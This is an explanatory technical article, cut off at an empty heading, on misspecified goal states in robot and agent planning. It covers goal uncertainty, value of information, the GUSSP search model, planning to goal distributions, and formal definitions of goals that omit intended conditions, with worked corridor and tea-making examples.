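# Misspecified goal states in planning and the reliability of autonomous agents

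## What a goal state is and how it can be wrong

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics concerned with choosing actions in advance to bring about a desired result, called the goal. The agent may be a robot, a piece of software or a language model with access to tools. Most planning research takes the goal as given and is about how to reach it. But a person has to express the goal in words or coordinates, or a sensor has to estimate it, and the goal the agent receives can differ from what the person wanted. The agent may then plan correctly and carry out every step, but still produce the wrong result.

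The stated goal is the one the agent receives. The intended goal is what the person wanted, including anything they left unsaid. A stated goal is misspecified when the agent can achieve it without achieving the intended one. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a formal definition of this idea.

### States, plans and goals

Suppose a robot has to carry a first-aid kit to an injured man in an office building. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the kit is, and which doors are open. The state space contains every situation that could arise, and LaValle notes in his textbook *Planning Algorithms* that in most applications it is far too large to write out. Ten true-or-false facts about the building allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion.

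Actions turn one state into another. In the simplest planning models, an action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To put the kit down in Room 4, the robot must be there and holding the kit; afterwards, the kit is in Room 4 and the gripper is empty. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, so a robot with a policy can try another door when it finds the nearest one locked.

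A goal state is one fully described state that the plan should reach. A goal condition is a partial description, and every state that matches it counts as success. "The kit is in Room 4" fixes one of the ten facts and leaves nine open, so 512 of the 1,024 combinations satisfy it. With a partial description, people don't have to specify the state of every door in the building. But it can also accept outcomes they would have rejected, such as a kit in Room 4 behind a door that the robot has locked.

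An agent can know its goal condition without knowing which state satisfies it. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) considers a rescue robot that has a map of a building and knows how many victims are inside, but only their possible locations. Such a robot can hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible location, and update it as it observes more. If a victim is in Room 4 with probability 0.7 and in Room 6 with probability 0.3, a policy based on that belief could send the robot to Room 4 and then, if nobody is there, to Room 6.

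### Distance and tolerance

In practice, robot planners usually work towards a single state. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, describe the habit: formally the goal is a set of acceptable states, but engineers commonly pick one member of the set and plan to that. The attraction is mathematical convenience. Once there is a single target g, a planner can measure how far any state x lies from it, in the simplest case as the straight-line distance

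d(x, g) = ‖x − g‖.

A planner can use this number to track progress or to steer its search towards promising routes. It can also look directly for the sequence of actions that makes the final distance small, usually with an added penalty for each step to keep the motion smooth. Robots that learn by trial and error can use the same number. For example, Farama maintains a simulation of an arm that has to reach a point, and offers a version in which the reward (the score the robot learns from) is the negative of the distance to the goal.

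No physical robot arrives at exactly g, so engineers add a tolerance ε and count the run as a success if the final distance is less than ε. In Farama's task, ε is 5 cm. In Nav2, which is widely used robot navigation software, *SimpleGoalChecker* defaults to 25 cm for position and 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) for heading. Conkey and Hermans object that a single tolerance has to cover random disturbances in the robot's motion, rounding errors, and uncertainty about the robot's location and the goal, with no way to separate them.

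The success test measures distance from the stated goal, even if that goal is wrong. Suppose a robot is bringing a kit to an injured man, and its target is an estimate that lies 20 cm from his hand. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the robot might stop 3 cm from the target and report success while the kit is between 17 and 23 cm from the hand. With a tolerance of 25 cm, it could stop as much as 45 cm from the hand and still pass. A tolerance is a reasonable way to allow for clumsy movement, but it gives the robot no information about where the target should have been.

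### Five ways a goal goes wrong

An agent may have only an estimate of the target's location. Saisubramanian and colleagues' rescue robot forms its belief from historical data or noisy sensors, so it faces goal uncertainty, meaning it does not know which of several possible goals is the intended one. A planner that needs a single state will tend to choose the most likely room and treat it as certain. With the probabilities above, the robot then delivers the kit to an empty room three times in ten. Conkey and Hermans would instead give the planner a goal distribution, which spreads probability over many states.

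A goal state can also become wrong because the target moves. If the injured man gets up and walks towards the exit, a robot with a fixed goal state still takes the kit to Room 4, which satisfies its goal test. The same problem arises in handing an object to a person or catching something in flight, because the correct target changes during the motion.

A goal state may look sensible but be unreachable. Conkey and Hermans placed a box at 100 random positions on a simulated table and, for each one, drew 100 plausible positions for a robot's hand to grasp it from. On average, the arm could not reach 39.5 of the 100. This case stretches the definition of a misspecified goal a little, since the robot cannot achieve the stated goal at all. It may still be able to achieve the intended goal, a firm hold on the box, with another grasp. A planner that only minimises distance to the goal state may not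 report the problem, and may return a plan that ends at the nearest point the arm can reach.

Other goals are incomplete. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a household robot whose owner asks for a cup of tea. The easiest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. The owner wanted good tea, but forgot to mention quality or did not realise that bad leaves were a possibility. More careful instructions would help only partly. Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water, because nobody imagines making it any other way. The goal may also fail to mention a side effect, a change that it neither requires nor forbids, such as a flooded worktop.

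Finally, an instruction can be underspecified, meaning that even in context it fits several different intended outcomes. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in language-model agents, gives the example of a music student who tells a tutoring program "this is too slow". The student may mean the playback speed, the pace of the lessons or the timing of one passage. The tea order had one obvious meaning, but its condition accepted too many cups of tea. The music program has to choose between largely unrelated goals, and a good plan for speeding up the lessons doesn't help a student who wanted faster playback.

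### Failures that look similar

If a robot leaves a first-aid kit in the wrong room, the fault may lie in its goal or in how it pursued that goal. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) draws this distinction for language-model agents that choose among software tools, but it applies to robots as well. An agent that picks the wrong tool makes a mistake relative to a known goal, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may follow a coherent and valid chain of steps to a result the user never wanted. A rough check is to ask whether the bad outcome would still be possible if everything about the agent except its goal were repaired.

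A wrong model of how actions work is a different fault from a wrong goal state. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) gives the example of a robot that has to turn on a light. It can move left and right and work the switch, but it meets a door that is missing from its planning model. The goal is correct, and the robot could achieve it with a corrected model. A smaller example of the same fault is a robot that does not know how much heating time one press of a microwave's "+" button adds.

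A robot can also misperceive its surroundings while its goal is correct. *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of a search robot in a building where green boxes stood for injured people and blue boxes for healthy ones. If the camera misidentified a blue box as green, the robot would report a casualty who was not there, although its goal, "report injured people", was correct. But when a sensor supplies the target itself, as with the estimated position of the man's hand, an error in perception becomes an error in the goal.

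Lack of skill is easier to recognise. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists training that stopped too early to find the best policy as one reason an agent may miss a target it is trying to reach. A robot with this problem heads for the right room but drops the kit on the way.

A learned system that pursues a goal nobody stated is the hardest case to tell apart from a misstated goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises experiments by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger (2022), in which agents kept their abilities in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal, even though the training reward had been correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. For example, a rescue robot might learn to look for red doors if every casualty in its training buildings lay beside one. Rewording the goal would not fix this, because the stated goal was correct.

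Much of the research on misspecified objectives concerns rewards rather than goals. A goal separates success from failure, whereas a reward function assigns a number to each state or action and so also determines how much of one thing the agent should give up for another. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect people to find goals much easier to state than rewards, but their tea example, which involves no reward function, shows that goals can be misspecified too.

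### Open worlds and reliability

Reliability means doing what the person intended, consistently, across the conditions the agent meets in use. Engineers often measure something narrower. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the reliability of language-model agents into consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability and safety, and deliberately leave out whether an agent has the right values. On their measure of consistent outcomes, an agent that fails a task on every run, such as a robot that takes the kit to the same wrong room every day, scores as well as one that succeeds on every run. This suits their purpose of separating reliability from ability, but it means that consistent behaviour is no evidence of a correct goal.

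An open world is a setting in which the designer has not listed every object, event and demand in advance. Most planners assume a closed world. According to Talamadupula and colleagues, they expect full knowledge of the starting state and goals specified up front. Their search robot shows how this assumption can fail. It starts with the goal of reaching the end of a hallway by a deadline. While it is on its way, the team learns that there may be injured people in the rooms on either side, and the robot receives the further goal of reporting them where the benefit justifies the cost. With only its original goal, the robot would have reached the end of the hallway on time without reporting any injured people.

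Software agents face the same conditions. *Work Agents* (2026) contrasts a programming task in which the request names the relevant files with one in which the agent must first find them and may also have to find out which actions it is allowed to take.

Some surprises in an open world leave the goal sound. If the model omits a door, "turn on the light" is still as good a goal as before. But the more varied the setting, the more ways there are to satisfy a goal condition, and the more likely it is that some of them are unacceptable. "Make a cup of tea" is an adequate instruction in a test kitchen with one tin of good tea, because the robot has only good tea to use. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot could follow the same instruction and use bad tea. A designer who had tested the instruction only in the first kitchen would have had no reason to doubt it.

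*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) observes that nobody can list in advance the right goal for every situation in a rich environment; with such a list, an agent would only need to look its goal up. In classical planning, the agent also cannot change its goal, so a goal that is wrong for a situation the designer did not foresee stays in place until a person intervenes.

Even planners built for open worlds can retain this weakness. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that checks and revises its guesses about where things are, what they are like and what its actions do. The system translates the instruction into a formal goal once, before this cycle begins, and doesn't check or revise that goal afterward. In one example, "Serve me a hot veggie burger at a desk" becomes the requirement that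 some hot vegetarian burger be at some desk. This leaves out the word "me", so a hot veggie burger on a desk in an empty room would satisfy the condition.

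## Theory: planning to one target when several are possible

A planner that works towards a single goal state has to pick one, even if the evidence supports several. How much this hurts performance depends on what counts as success and on what the agent could still find out before it commits. A small example with exact numbers shows both effects.

### A corridor with two possible targets

A robot with a first-aid kit stands at position 0 in a corridor. An injured man is either at A, 10 m to the left, with probability 0.6, or at B, 4 m to the right, with probability 0.4. A sensor 2 m to the left shows where he is, but the robot has to go there to read it. The shorter the distance the robot travels, the better the plan. The robot recognises the man when it reaches him.

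A planner that treats the most likely location as the goal state sends the robot to A. The trip is 10 m long and succeeds 60% of the time.

If the robot is prepared to search both places, it always finds him. Going to A first means travelling 10 m if he is there and 24 m if he isn't, because B is 14 m back the other way. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 24 = 15.6 m. If it goes to B first, the robot travels 4 m or 18 m, which averages 12.4 m. So the better search starts with B, the less likely place, because it is much closer.

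Using the sensor improves on both. The robot goes 2 m left, takes the reading, and then travels either 8 m further to A or 6 m back to B, so the average distance is 2 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.2 m.

| Plan | Distance if he is at A | Distance if he is at B | Average | Finds him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stop | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 60% of the time |
| A, then B if necessary | 10 m | 24 m | 15.6 m | always |
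| B, then A if necessary | 18 m | 4 m | 12.4 m | always |
| Read the sensor first | 10 m | 8 m | 9.2 m | always |

The robot committed to A passes the sensor on its way and could take a reading without a detour, but it ignores the sensor because no step in its plan depends on the result. Aiming for the weighted average of the two locations doesn't help either, because that average is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 4 = −4.4, a point 4.4 m to the left where there is nobody.

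A common compromise is to commit to one target and replan when new information arrives. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two versions, in which the robot heads for either the most likely or the closest candidate and picks another if that one is wrong. *Imagine-TAMP* (2026) uses a related strategy for a robot arm finding an object hidden in clutter. In the corridor, a robot that heads for A and replans as soon as it passes the sensor also averages 9.2 m, but only because the sensor happens to lie on the way to A. If the probabilities were swapped, the same robot would go right, miss the sensor and average 9.6 m, whereas going to the sensor first would average 8.8 m.

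### What information is worth

The value of information is the improvement in the expected result if the agent learns something before it commits. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which describes an assistant that decides whether to question its user, traces the idea to work by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. In terms of cost, it is

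VoI = min over a of E[C(a)] − Σ P(y) · min over a of E[C(a) | y],

where a stands for a plan, C(a) for its cost, and y for a possible reading, and the sum runs over all readings. The first part is the cost of the best plan the agent can choose now. The second is the average cost if it can choose a plan to suit each reading.

Without the sensor, the best plan in the corridor averages 12.4 m. A robot that knew the man's location from the start would travel 10 m or 4 m, an average of 7.6 m, so knowing his location would save 4.8 m. Going to the sensor adds no distance if the man is at A, because it is on the way, but adds 4 m if he is at B, or 1.6 m on average. Using the sensor therefore reduces the average distance from 12.4 m to 9.2 m, a net saving of 3.2 m.

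*Act or Clarify?* (2026), a paper on when people ask clarifying questions, uses expected regret, which is the same quantity in another form. Regret is how much the best available action loses compared with the action the agent would have taken with full information. Going to B first loses nothing if the man is at B and 8 m if he is at A. The probability that he is at A is 0.6, so the expected regret is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 m, as before.

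For agents that put questions to people, *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a stopping rule. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each question, and acts as soon as no question has a positive net value. The corridor robot can apply the same rule to its sensor. If p is the probability that the man is at A, the robot's average distance is 8 + 2p metres if it uses the sensor and 4 + 14p metres if it goes straight to B. These are equal at p = 1/3. Below that, the robot should skip the sensor, even though at p = 0.3 it is almost as uncertain about the man's location as at p = 0.6.

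The value of a reading is different from the amount of information in it. Free information cannot worsen the expected result of an agent that uses it correctly, but it improves that result only if some reading would change the plan. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) raises the concern that a planner that maximises information gain may waste time exploring states it is uncertain about, even if they are unlikely to reveal what the person wants.

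### When one point is enough

The corridor is hard on single-target planning because the robot either reaches the man or doesn't. If the penalty is instead the squared distance between the robot's final position x and the true target G, one point is all it needs. Write μ for the mean of G. Then

E[(x − G)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(G).

The robot controls only the first term, which is zero at the mean. The variance is the expected penalty that remains however well the robot aims. In the corridor the variance is 0.6 × 5.6² + 0.4 × 8.4² = 47.04 m², so the empty spot at −4.4 has an expected penalty of 47.04, compared with 78.4 at A and 117.6 at B. That spot would be a sensible choice for a robot whose job was to stay fairly close to the man wherever he was, but it is useless for delivering a kit. If the penalty is plain distance instead, the best aim is the median, and under hit-or-miss scoring with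 a small tolerance it is the most probable location. In the corridor both are A.

The result for squared error extends to a whole sequence of movements. Suppose each command changes the robot's position linearly, and the cost is the squared final distance plus the squared effort. Uncertainty about the target then adds the same amount to every plan's cost, so it doesn't change which plan is best. If the robot gets new readings as it moves, and their accuracy doesn't depend on its actions, it can do as well as any policy could by updating the mean and aiming at it again. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the agent acts as if its current estimate were certain. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, describe it as the simplest and most widely used policy for problems with hidden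 quantities. The policy is optimal with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, but generally not otherwise.

Bar-Shalom and Tse gave the classic condition for certainty equivalence in 1974. For linear dynamics and quadratic cost, they claimed that it holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the agent's actions do not affect the spread of its estimate. An action has a dual effect if it moves the system and also changes how well the agent knows the system's state. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in one half of the proof. The absence of a dual effect does guarantee certainty equivalence, but certainty equivalence can also hold when there is a dual effect. In their counterexample, a sensor reports only whether a position is positive or negative, and only at every second step. The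 action shifts the position and so changes how much the next report reveals. The report reveals most when both answers are equally likely, and the certainty-equivalent action happens to make them equally likely.

Even when the mean is the best place to aim, it may not be enough to decide whether to move yet. Suppose a robot hand has to stop within 5 cm of a target along a line, and its belief about the target's position is a bell curve. The best place to aim is the centre of the curve. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the hand succeeds about 99% of the time, and if it is 10 cm, about 38%. A planner that receives only the mean produces the same plan in both cases, although in the second the robot would probably do better to look again.

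### When actions affect what the agent learns

Wang and colleagues study the dual effect in a model with one unknown number θ. The agent chooses an input u and observes y = θu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. If the agent's variance for θ is P before the observation, it is P/(1 + Pu²) afterwards. When P = 1, an input of 3 reduces the variance to 0.1, while an input of 0 leaves it at 1.

Suppose that the right input is θ itself and the agent's loss at each step is the squared error. If the agent acts on its current estimate of θ, and that estimate is 0, it applies an input of 0. It then observes only noise, learns nothing, and applies 0 again, with an average loss of 1 per step until the task ends. An input of 1 would raise the average loss to 2 at the first step but reduce it to 0.5 or less at each later step, so by the third step the total would be no higher than if the agent had kept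 applying 0. Wang and colleagues also show that, even with a dual effect, the certainty-equivalent input is still the best one for a step if the expected future loss is the same whichever input the agent chooses.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish feedback controllers, which use the measurements they already have, from closed-loop controllers, which also take into account the measurements they expect to make later when choosing the present action. The robot that replans only after coming across the sensor uses feedback control, while the one that sets out for the sensor uses closed-loop control because it anticipates the reading.

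They tested the difference on a two-step problem in which the controller did not know how strongly the system would respond to its input. When the estimated response was zero, the certainty-equivalent controller did nothing at first and had an average cost of 24.1. The best first input, found by simulating each candidate 10,000 times, reduced this to 17.6. In five of the other six cases, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, because a large input is risky when the response to it is poorly known. A controller that anticipates information therefore does not always act more boldly. Their own approximate method for balancing caution against probing did not always beat simpler ones.

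The dual effect can arise in a system that is otherwise linear and Gaussian. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example with a sensor whose noise variance is 1 + x² at position x, so it works best near zero. Before the reading, the agent's belief has variance 2. The reading provides 0.55 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) if the agent stays at 0, but only 0.17 nats if it moves to 2. With constant noise, the two amounts would be equal. Cameras that work better up close also have noise that depends on position. The corridor is an extreme case, since its sensor reveals everything at one position and nothing elsewhere.

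### A search model with an uncertain goal

Planners often model travel with uncertain outcomes as a stochastic shortest path problem, which has states, actions, the probability of each outcome, the cost of each action, a starting state and a set of goal states. The task is to find the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost, which requires knowing the goals. The Goal Uncertain Stochastic Shortest Path (GUSSP) model of Saisubramanian and colleagues removes this requirement.

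The GUSSP model adds a list of potential goals. A goal configuration, g, says which of them are real, and it can contain more than one, so that a building can hold several victims. Ten potential locations allow 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 configurations. A complete state is a pair ⟨s, g⟩. The robot can always observe s, which includes its own position, but it cannot observe g directly, and g does not change. After each action the robot receives an observation ω and updates its belief:

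b′(g) = η · O(ω | s′, g) · b(g).

Here s′ is the state the robot has just reached, O is the probability of receiving ω there if g is the true configuration, and η rescales the results to add up to 1. The search ends when the robot is certain it is at a goal.

The corridor has two configurations, one with the man at A and one with him at B, and the robot initially gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A sensor reading of A has probability 1 if he is at A and 0 if he is at B, so after that reading the robot's belief changes to 1 and 0. In an empty stretch of corridor, the robot's observations are equally likely in both configurations, so its belief stays the same.

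The optimal policy satisfies the equation

V(b) = min over a of [C(b, a) + Σ P(ω | b, a) · V(b′)],

in which V(b) is the lowest expected cost from belief b, including the robot's position, and the sum covers every observation that might follow action a. For the trip to the sensor, the bracket comes to 2 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.2 m. The sum credits the reading before the robot has taken it, so the planner needs no extra reward for curiosity.

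### Why certain or empty observations help

Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the robot learns for certain whether particular candidate goals are real when it reaches a potential goal or a landmark, such as the corridor's sensor, and that it learns nothing elsewhere.

This keeps the number of beliefs finite. An informative observation can only confirm candidates or rule them out, and an uninformative one leaves the belief unchanged. If exactly one of n candidates is real, the belief depends only on which candidates are left, so there are at most 2^n − 1 beliefs. The corridor has three: the original one, certainty about A and certainty about B.

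The published proof is slightly too simple, because it considers only beliefs that stay the same or become 0 or 1. If three rooms have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the robot finds the first one empty, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The conclusion still holds, because there are only finitely many sets of rooms to rule out.

With finitely many beliefs, the planner can treat each combination of belief and position as a state in an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. This larger problem has known goals, the states in which the robot is certain it has arrived, so standard algorithms can find the optimal policy. But twenty candidates already allow more than a million beliefs, so Saisubramanian and colleagues also offer the commit-and-replan shortcuts and a heuristic. The heuristic is a quick lower bound on the remaining cost that helps the search avoid hopeless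 branches. It multiplies the distance to each configuration by the probability that the configuration is wrong and takes the smallest result. It never overestimates, but it falls to zero once the robot is certain of its goal, when the plain distance would be a better guide.

The guarantee no longer holds when observations are noisy. If the corridor sensor is right 90% of the time, one reading that favours A raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.93, and a second independent one raises it to 0.99, but no number of readings brings it to 1. Each sequence of readings can produce a different belief, so with |Ω| possible observations, the number of beliefs can grow in proportion to |Ω|^h over h steps. With no limit on the number of steps, there can be infinitely many beliefs, and in the worst case no algorithm is certain to find the optimal policy.

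A robot that takes one reading that is 90% reliable and then tries the more likely place first travels 10.56 m on average, compared with 12.4 m without the sensor. But planning with fallible readings requires a more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which any part of the state can be hidden and any observation can be wrong. *LEGS-POMDP* (2026) uses one for a robot that searches for an object by following a person's possibly ambiguous words and gestures. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) reports that a simulated rover planning in this way makes deliberate detours to settle uncertain observations. Other planners, such as the one in *Seeing is Believing* (2025), still assume that observations are exactly correct.

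If no useful observation is available, an agent can look for one plan that works for every likely possibility. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a method that collects the most likely states of a scene until their total probability passes a threshold, then searches for a plan that is valid in all of them. The method deals with uncertainty about the starting state, but it would also work for goals. In the corridor, a threshold of 0.6 requires only the trip to A, while a higher one requires visiting both places, which takes at least 18 m of travel.

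### A proposition that fails in the corridor

One of the theoretical results in the GUSSP paper is wrong as stated. According to this result, when movement is predictable, the optimal policy is the minimum arborescence of a graph, the lowest-weight set of one-way links that connects the start to every potential goal. The link from x to y has weight d(x, y) · (1 − b(y)), the distance multiplied by the probability that y is not the goal.

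In the corridor example without the sensor, the link from the start to A has weight 10 × 0.4 = 4, and the link from the start to B has weight 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Linking A to B would add 8.4, and linking B to A would add 5.6. The two links from the start therefore have the lowest total weight, 6.4. But the robot cannot set off in both directions at once. Its true optimum is 12.4 m, and even a robot that knew the man's location would average 7.6 m.

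Results on the difficulty of search also count against the proposition. Computers can find a minimum arborescence quickly, but *Searching a fixed graph* (Koutsoupias, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1996) shows that minimising the expected time to reach an unknown location is NP-complete. A fast method for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. *Exact and approximation algorithms for the expanding search problem* (2019) notes that the search stays hard even if the map is a tree, with no loops. The other GUSSP results do not rely on this proposition.

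### Planning to a goal distribution

A search robot can list its candidate rooms, but an arm reaching for a moving hand faces a continuous range of targets. Conkey and Hermans represent the goal by a probability density p_g over final states, and derive an objective for the planner from a method called planning as inference. They begin by assigning each trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions, a likelihood of being optimal:

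p(optimal | τ) = p_g(x_T) · exp(−α Σ c_t).

The likelihood is high if the final state x_T has a high density under the goal distribution and the running costs c_t along the way are low. The number α sets the weight of those costs. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior p₀ over trajectories, and the planner looks for the distribution q that comes closest to the result. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q − log p], which is zero when the two distributions match. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the planner has to minimise

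H(q(x_T), p_g) + E_q[α Σ c_t] + KL(q(τ) ‖ p₀(τ)).

The cross-entropy H(q, p_g) = −∫ q(x) log p_g(x) dx is small when the robot is likely to finish where the goal density is high. The middle term is the expected running cost, which can represent energy use or proximity to obstacles. The divergence from the prior penalizes trajectories that are unlikely under the prior, such as jerky ones. If the plan is a fixed sequence of actions and the prior over actions is uniform, this term is the same for every plan and can be ignored.

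Conkey and Hermans also consider replacing the cross-entropy with the KL divergence between the final state and the goal. The two differ by the entropy of the final state, a measure of its spread. Minimising the cross-entropy favours finishing as close as possible to a peak of the goal distribution, whereas minimising the divergence favours reproducing the distribution's spread. That can be the right aim if the spread is itself wanted, as when several robots have to cover an area, but not if the spread represents ignorance about where one man is. A robot that went to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, at random, would match the goal distribution perfectly but find him with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.6 if it always went to A.

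### One peak and two

Suppose the goal distribution is a round Gaussian, with mean μ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy is then

E[‖x_T − μ‖²] / (2σ²).

This is the expected squared distance to the mean, divided by 2σ². The planner aims at the same point as it would if μ were its goal state, and σ only changes how much distance matters compared with running costs. For example, let μ be 4 m away and let the running cost of moving u metres be 0.1u². The best plan moves 3.33 m when σ = 1 m and 1.43 m when σ = 3 m. A less certain robot therefore moves less, but does not gather more information. A single goal state with a different weight on distance could produce the same behaviour. The published derivation omits the ½ in the Gaussian exponent. This makes no difference when distance is the only term, but it changes the balance when there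 is a running cost. With σ = 1 m, the plan would then move 3.64 m.

A goal distribution could add most when it has two peaks, and the result then depends on the direction of the comparison. The objective above uses the information projection, or I-projection, which averages −log p_g over the places where the robot might finish and leads to a plan that ends near one of the peaks. The moment projection, or M-projection, averages −log q over the possible goals, and so penalises any plan that leaves part of the goal distribution uncovered. If the robot's final position is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, minimising this average is the same as minimising the expected squared distance to the goal. In the corridor, the M-projection therefore sends the robot to the empty spot 4.4 m to the left.

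Conkey and Hermans show the contrast in two dimensions, where the M-projection plan stops between the peaks. They recommend the I-projection for most planning problems and suggest the M-projection for tasks like surveillance, in which a robot must stay near several targets.

The I-projection has its own weakness, since the peak it selects can depend on the solver's initial guess. Even a perfect solver would have to trade probability against distance. If the corridor has equally narrow peaks at A and B, A's higher probability gives it an advantage of log 0.6 − log 0.4 = 0.41 in the objective. But A is 6 m further away, so a running cost of more than about 0.07 per metre makes B the better target. The choice therefore depends on a weight that somebody has to set, whereas the search model compares the average distances needed to find the man.

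### A step that does not hold

The I-projection fails on a goal region with hard edges. The goal density is zero outside the region, its logarithm there is minus infinity, and a robot with Gaussian uncertainty always has some chance of finishing outside. Every plan then has an infinite cost. Conkey and Hermans therefore use the M-projection for such regions, with a uniform density over the region 𝒢. This means choosing the plan that maximises

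∫ log q(x) dx over 𝒢.

In the next line of their derivation this becomes

∫ q(x) dx over 𝒢,

which is the probability of finishing inside the region. In general the two objectives prefer different plans.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the region runs from −1 to 1 m and two plans both finish at 0 on average, with standard deviations of 0.2 m and 0.58 m. The more precise plan ends inside the region more than 99.999% of the time, and the other about 92% of the time. But the average log density over the region is −3.5 for the precise plan and −0.9 for the other, so the first objective gives the higher score to the plan that misses more often. The logarithm heavily penalises a plan that is very unlikely to finish near the edges, even though the task does not require finishing there.

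The two objectives agree when every plan has the same spread and only the centre can move, since both then choose the middle of this interval. They also agree for a single goal point, because maximising the logarithm of a density at one point also maximises the density. The log objective also gives a lower bound on the probability of success, but the bound can be very loose. For the precise plan in the example, it is only 6%.

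### Beliefs the planner takes as given

Conkey and Hermans's objective doesn't reward the robot for learning more about its goal. The goal distribution stays fixed while the robot plans, so a plan to A in the corridor goes past the sensor just as it did with a single goal state. Replanning helps only if the robot happens to get a useful reading along the way. Conkey and Hermans recognise this gap. In one of their tasks, a robot chases a moving target and gets more accurate readings as it approaches, so its actions affect its next goal distribution. They suggest that the M-projection could encourage exploration in this case if the planner had a model of what it would observe, but they leave this to later work.

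The GUSSP model accounts for learning, but both approaches need an initial belief supplied from outside, and an error in that belief carries over to the plan. If the corridor robot assigns A a probability of 0.2, it goes straight to B. If the true probability is 0.6, it travels 12.4 m on average when it could have averaged 9.2 m. It still finds the man. But if its belief gives his real location a probability of zero, no observation can raise that probability, because the update rule multiplies it by the likelihood of each new observation.

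## Theory: goal conditions that leave something out

The corridor robot at least had information that its goal was uncertain. A robot asked for a cup of tea receives a single goal condition, and nothing in the condition shows that it is incomplete.

### A definition

Mechergui and Sreedharan define the problem for classical planning, where every action has a certain effect and a state is the set of facts that are true in it. Let G be the set of facts in the stated goal, G* the set in the intended goal, and result(π) the state the robot reaches by carrying out plan π. The stated goal is misaligned, their word for misspecified, if there is at least one plan π such that

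result(π) contains all of G, but not all of G*.

In the paper's tea example, G requires only that there is a cup of tea. G* also requires that the tea came from good leaves. Suppose the robot can make tea from the poor leaves in three actions: take the leaves, boil the water and pour. The good leaves are on a high shelf, so the robot has to fetch and attach a long gripper first, which brings the total to five actions. Both plans achieve G, but only the longer one achieves G*, so the goal is misaligned, and a planner that minimises the number of actions uses the poor leaves.

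The definition depends on what the robot can actually do and the state it actually starts from, not on what the person believed about either. An unreachable goal never counts as misspecified, because if no plan achieves G, then no plan achieves G without G*.

A single bad plan is enough for a goal to fail this test, even if the robot would never choose that plan. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses a narrower test for reward functions, which a reward fails only if at least one of the robot's optimal policies violates something the person expected. Suppose somebody swaps the two tins, so the good leaves are now easier to reach. The three-action plan then makes good tea, and the order would pass the narrower test. It still fails the wider test, because the robot could make poor tea by following a longer plan. The narrower test shows what an optimal robot will do with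 the tins where they are now, while the wider test also shows what could go wrong if somebody swaps them back.

### Why a planner drops what the condition omits

If the stated goal G only leaves out conditions from the intended goal G*, every plan that achieves G* also achieves G. The lowest-cost plan for G therefore never costs more than the lowest-cost plan for G*. If it costs less, even by one action, a cost-minimising planner is certain to miss the intended goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

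Whether a fact omitted from the goal will be true after the plan runs depends largely on whether it is already true. In a classical model, an action changes only the facts listed among its effects, so a standing vase stays upright unless some action in the plan knocks it over. Good tea does not exist yet, so a planner whose goal is only to make tea will produce good tea only if the plan it ranks best happens to do so.

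Omitting a condition does no harm if every way of achieving the stated goal also achieves the omitted part. For example, if the only tea in a kitchen is good, every plan for making tea there uses good tea. An omission is also harmless if the optimal plan happens to achieve the omitted condition or keep it true. Most omissions are harmless in one of these ways, which is why people can give short instructions and usually get what they want. But the small risks add up. If an instruction leaves out 20 conditions and a plan independently respects each with probability 0.98, it respects all 20 only 67% of the time.

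### Why people leave things out

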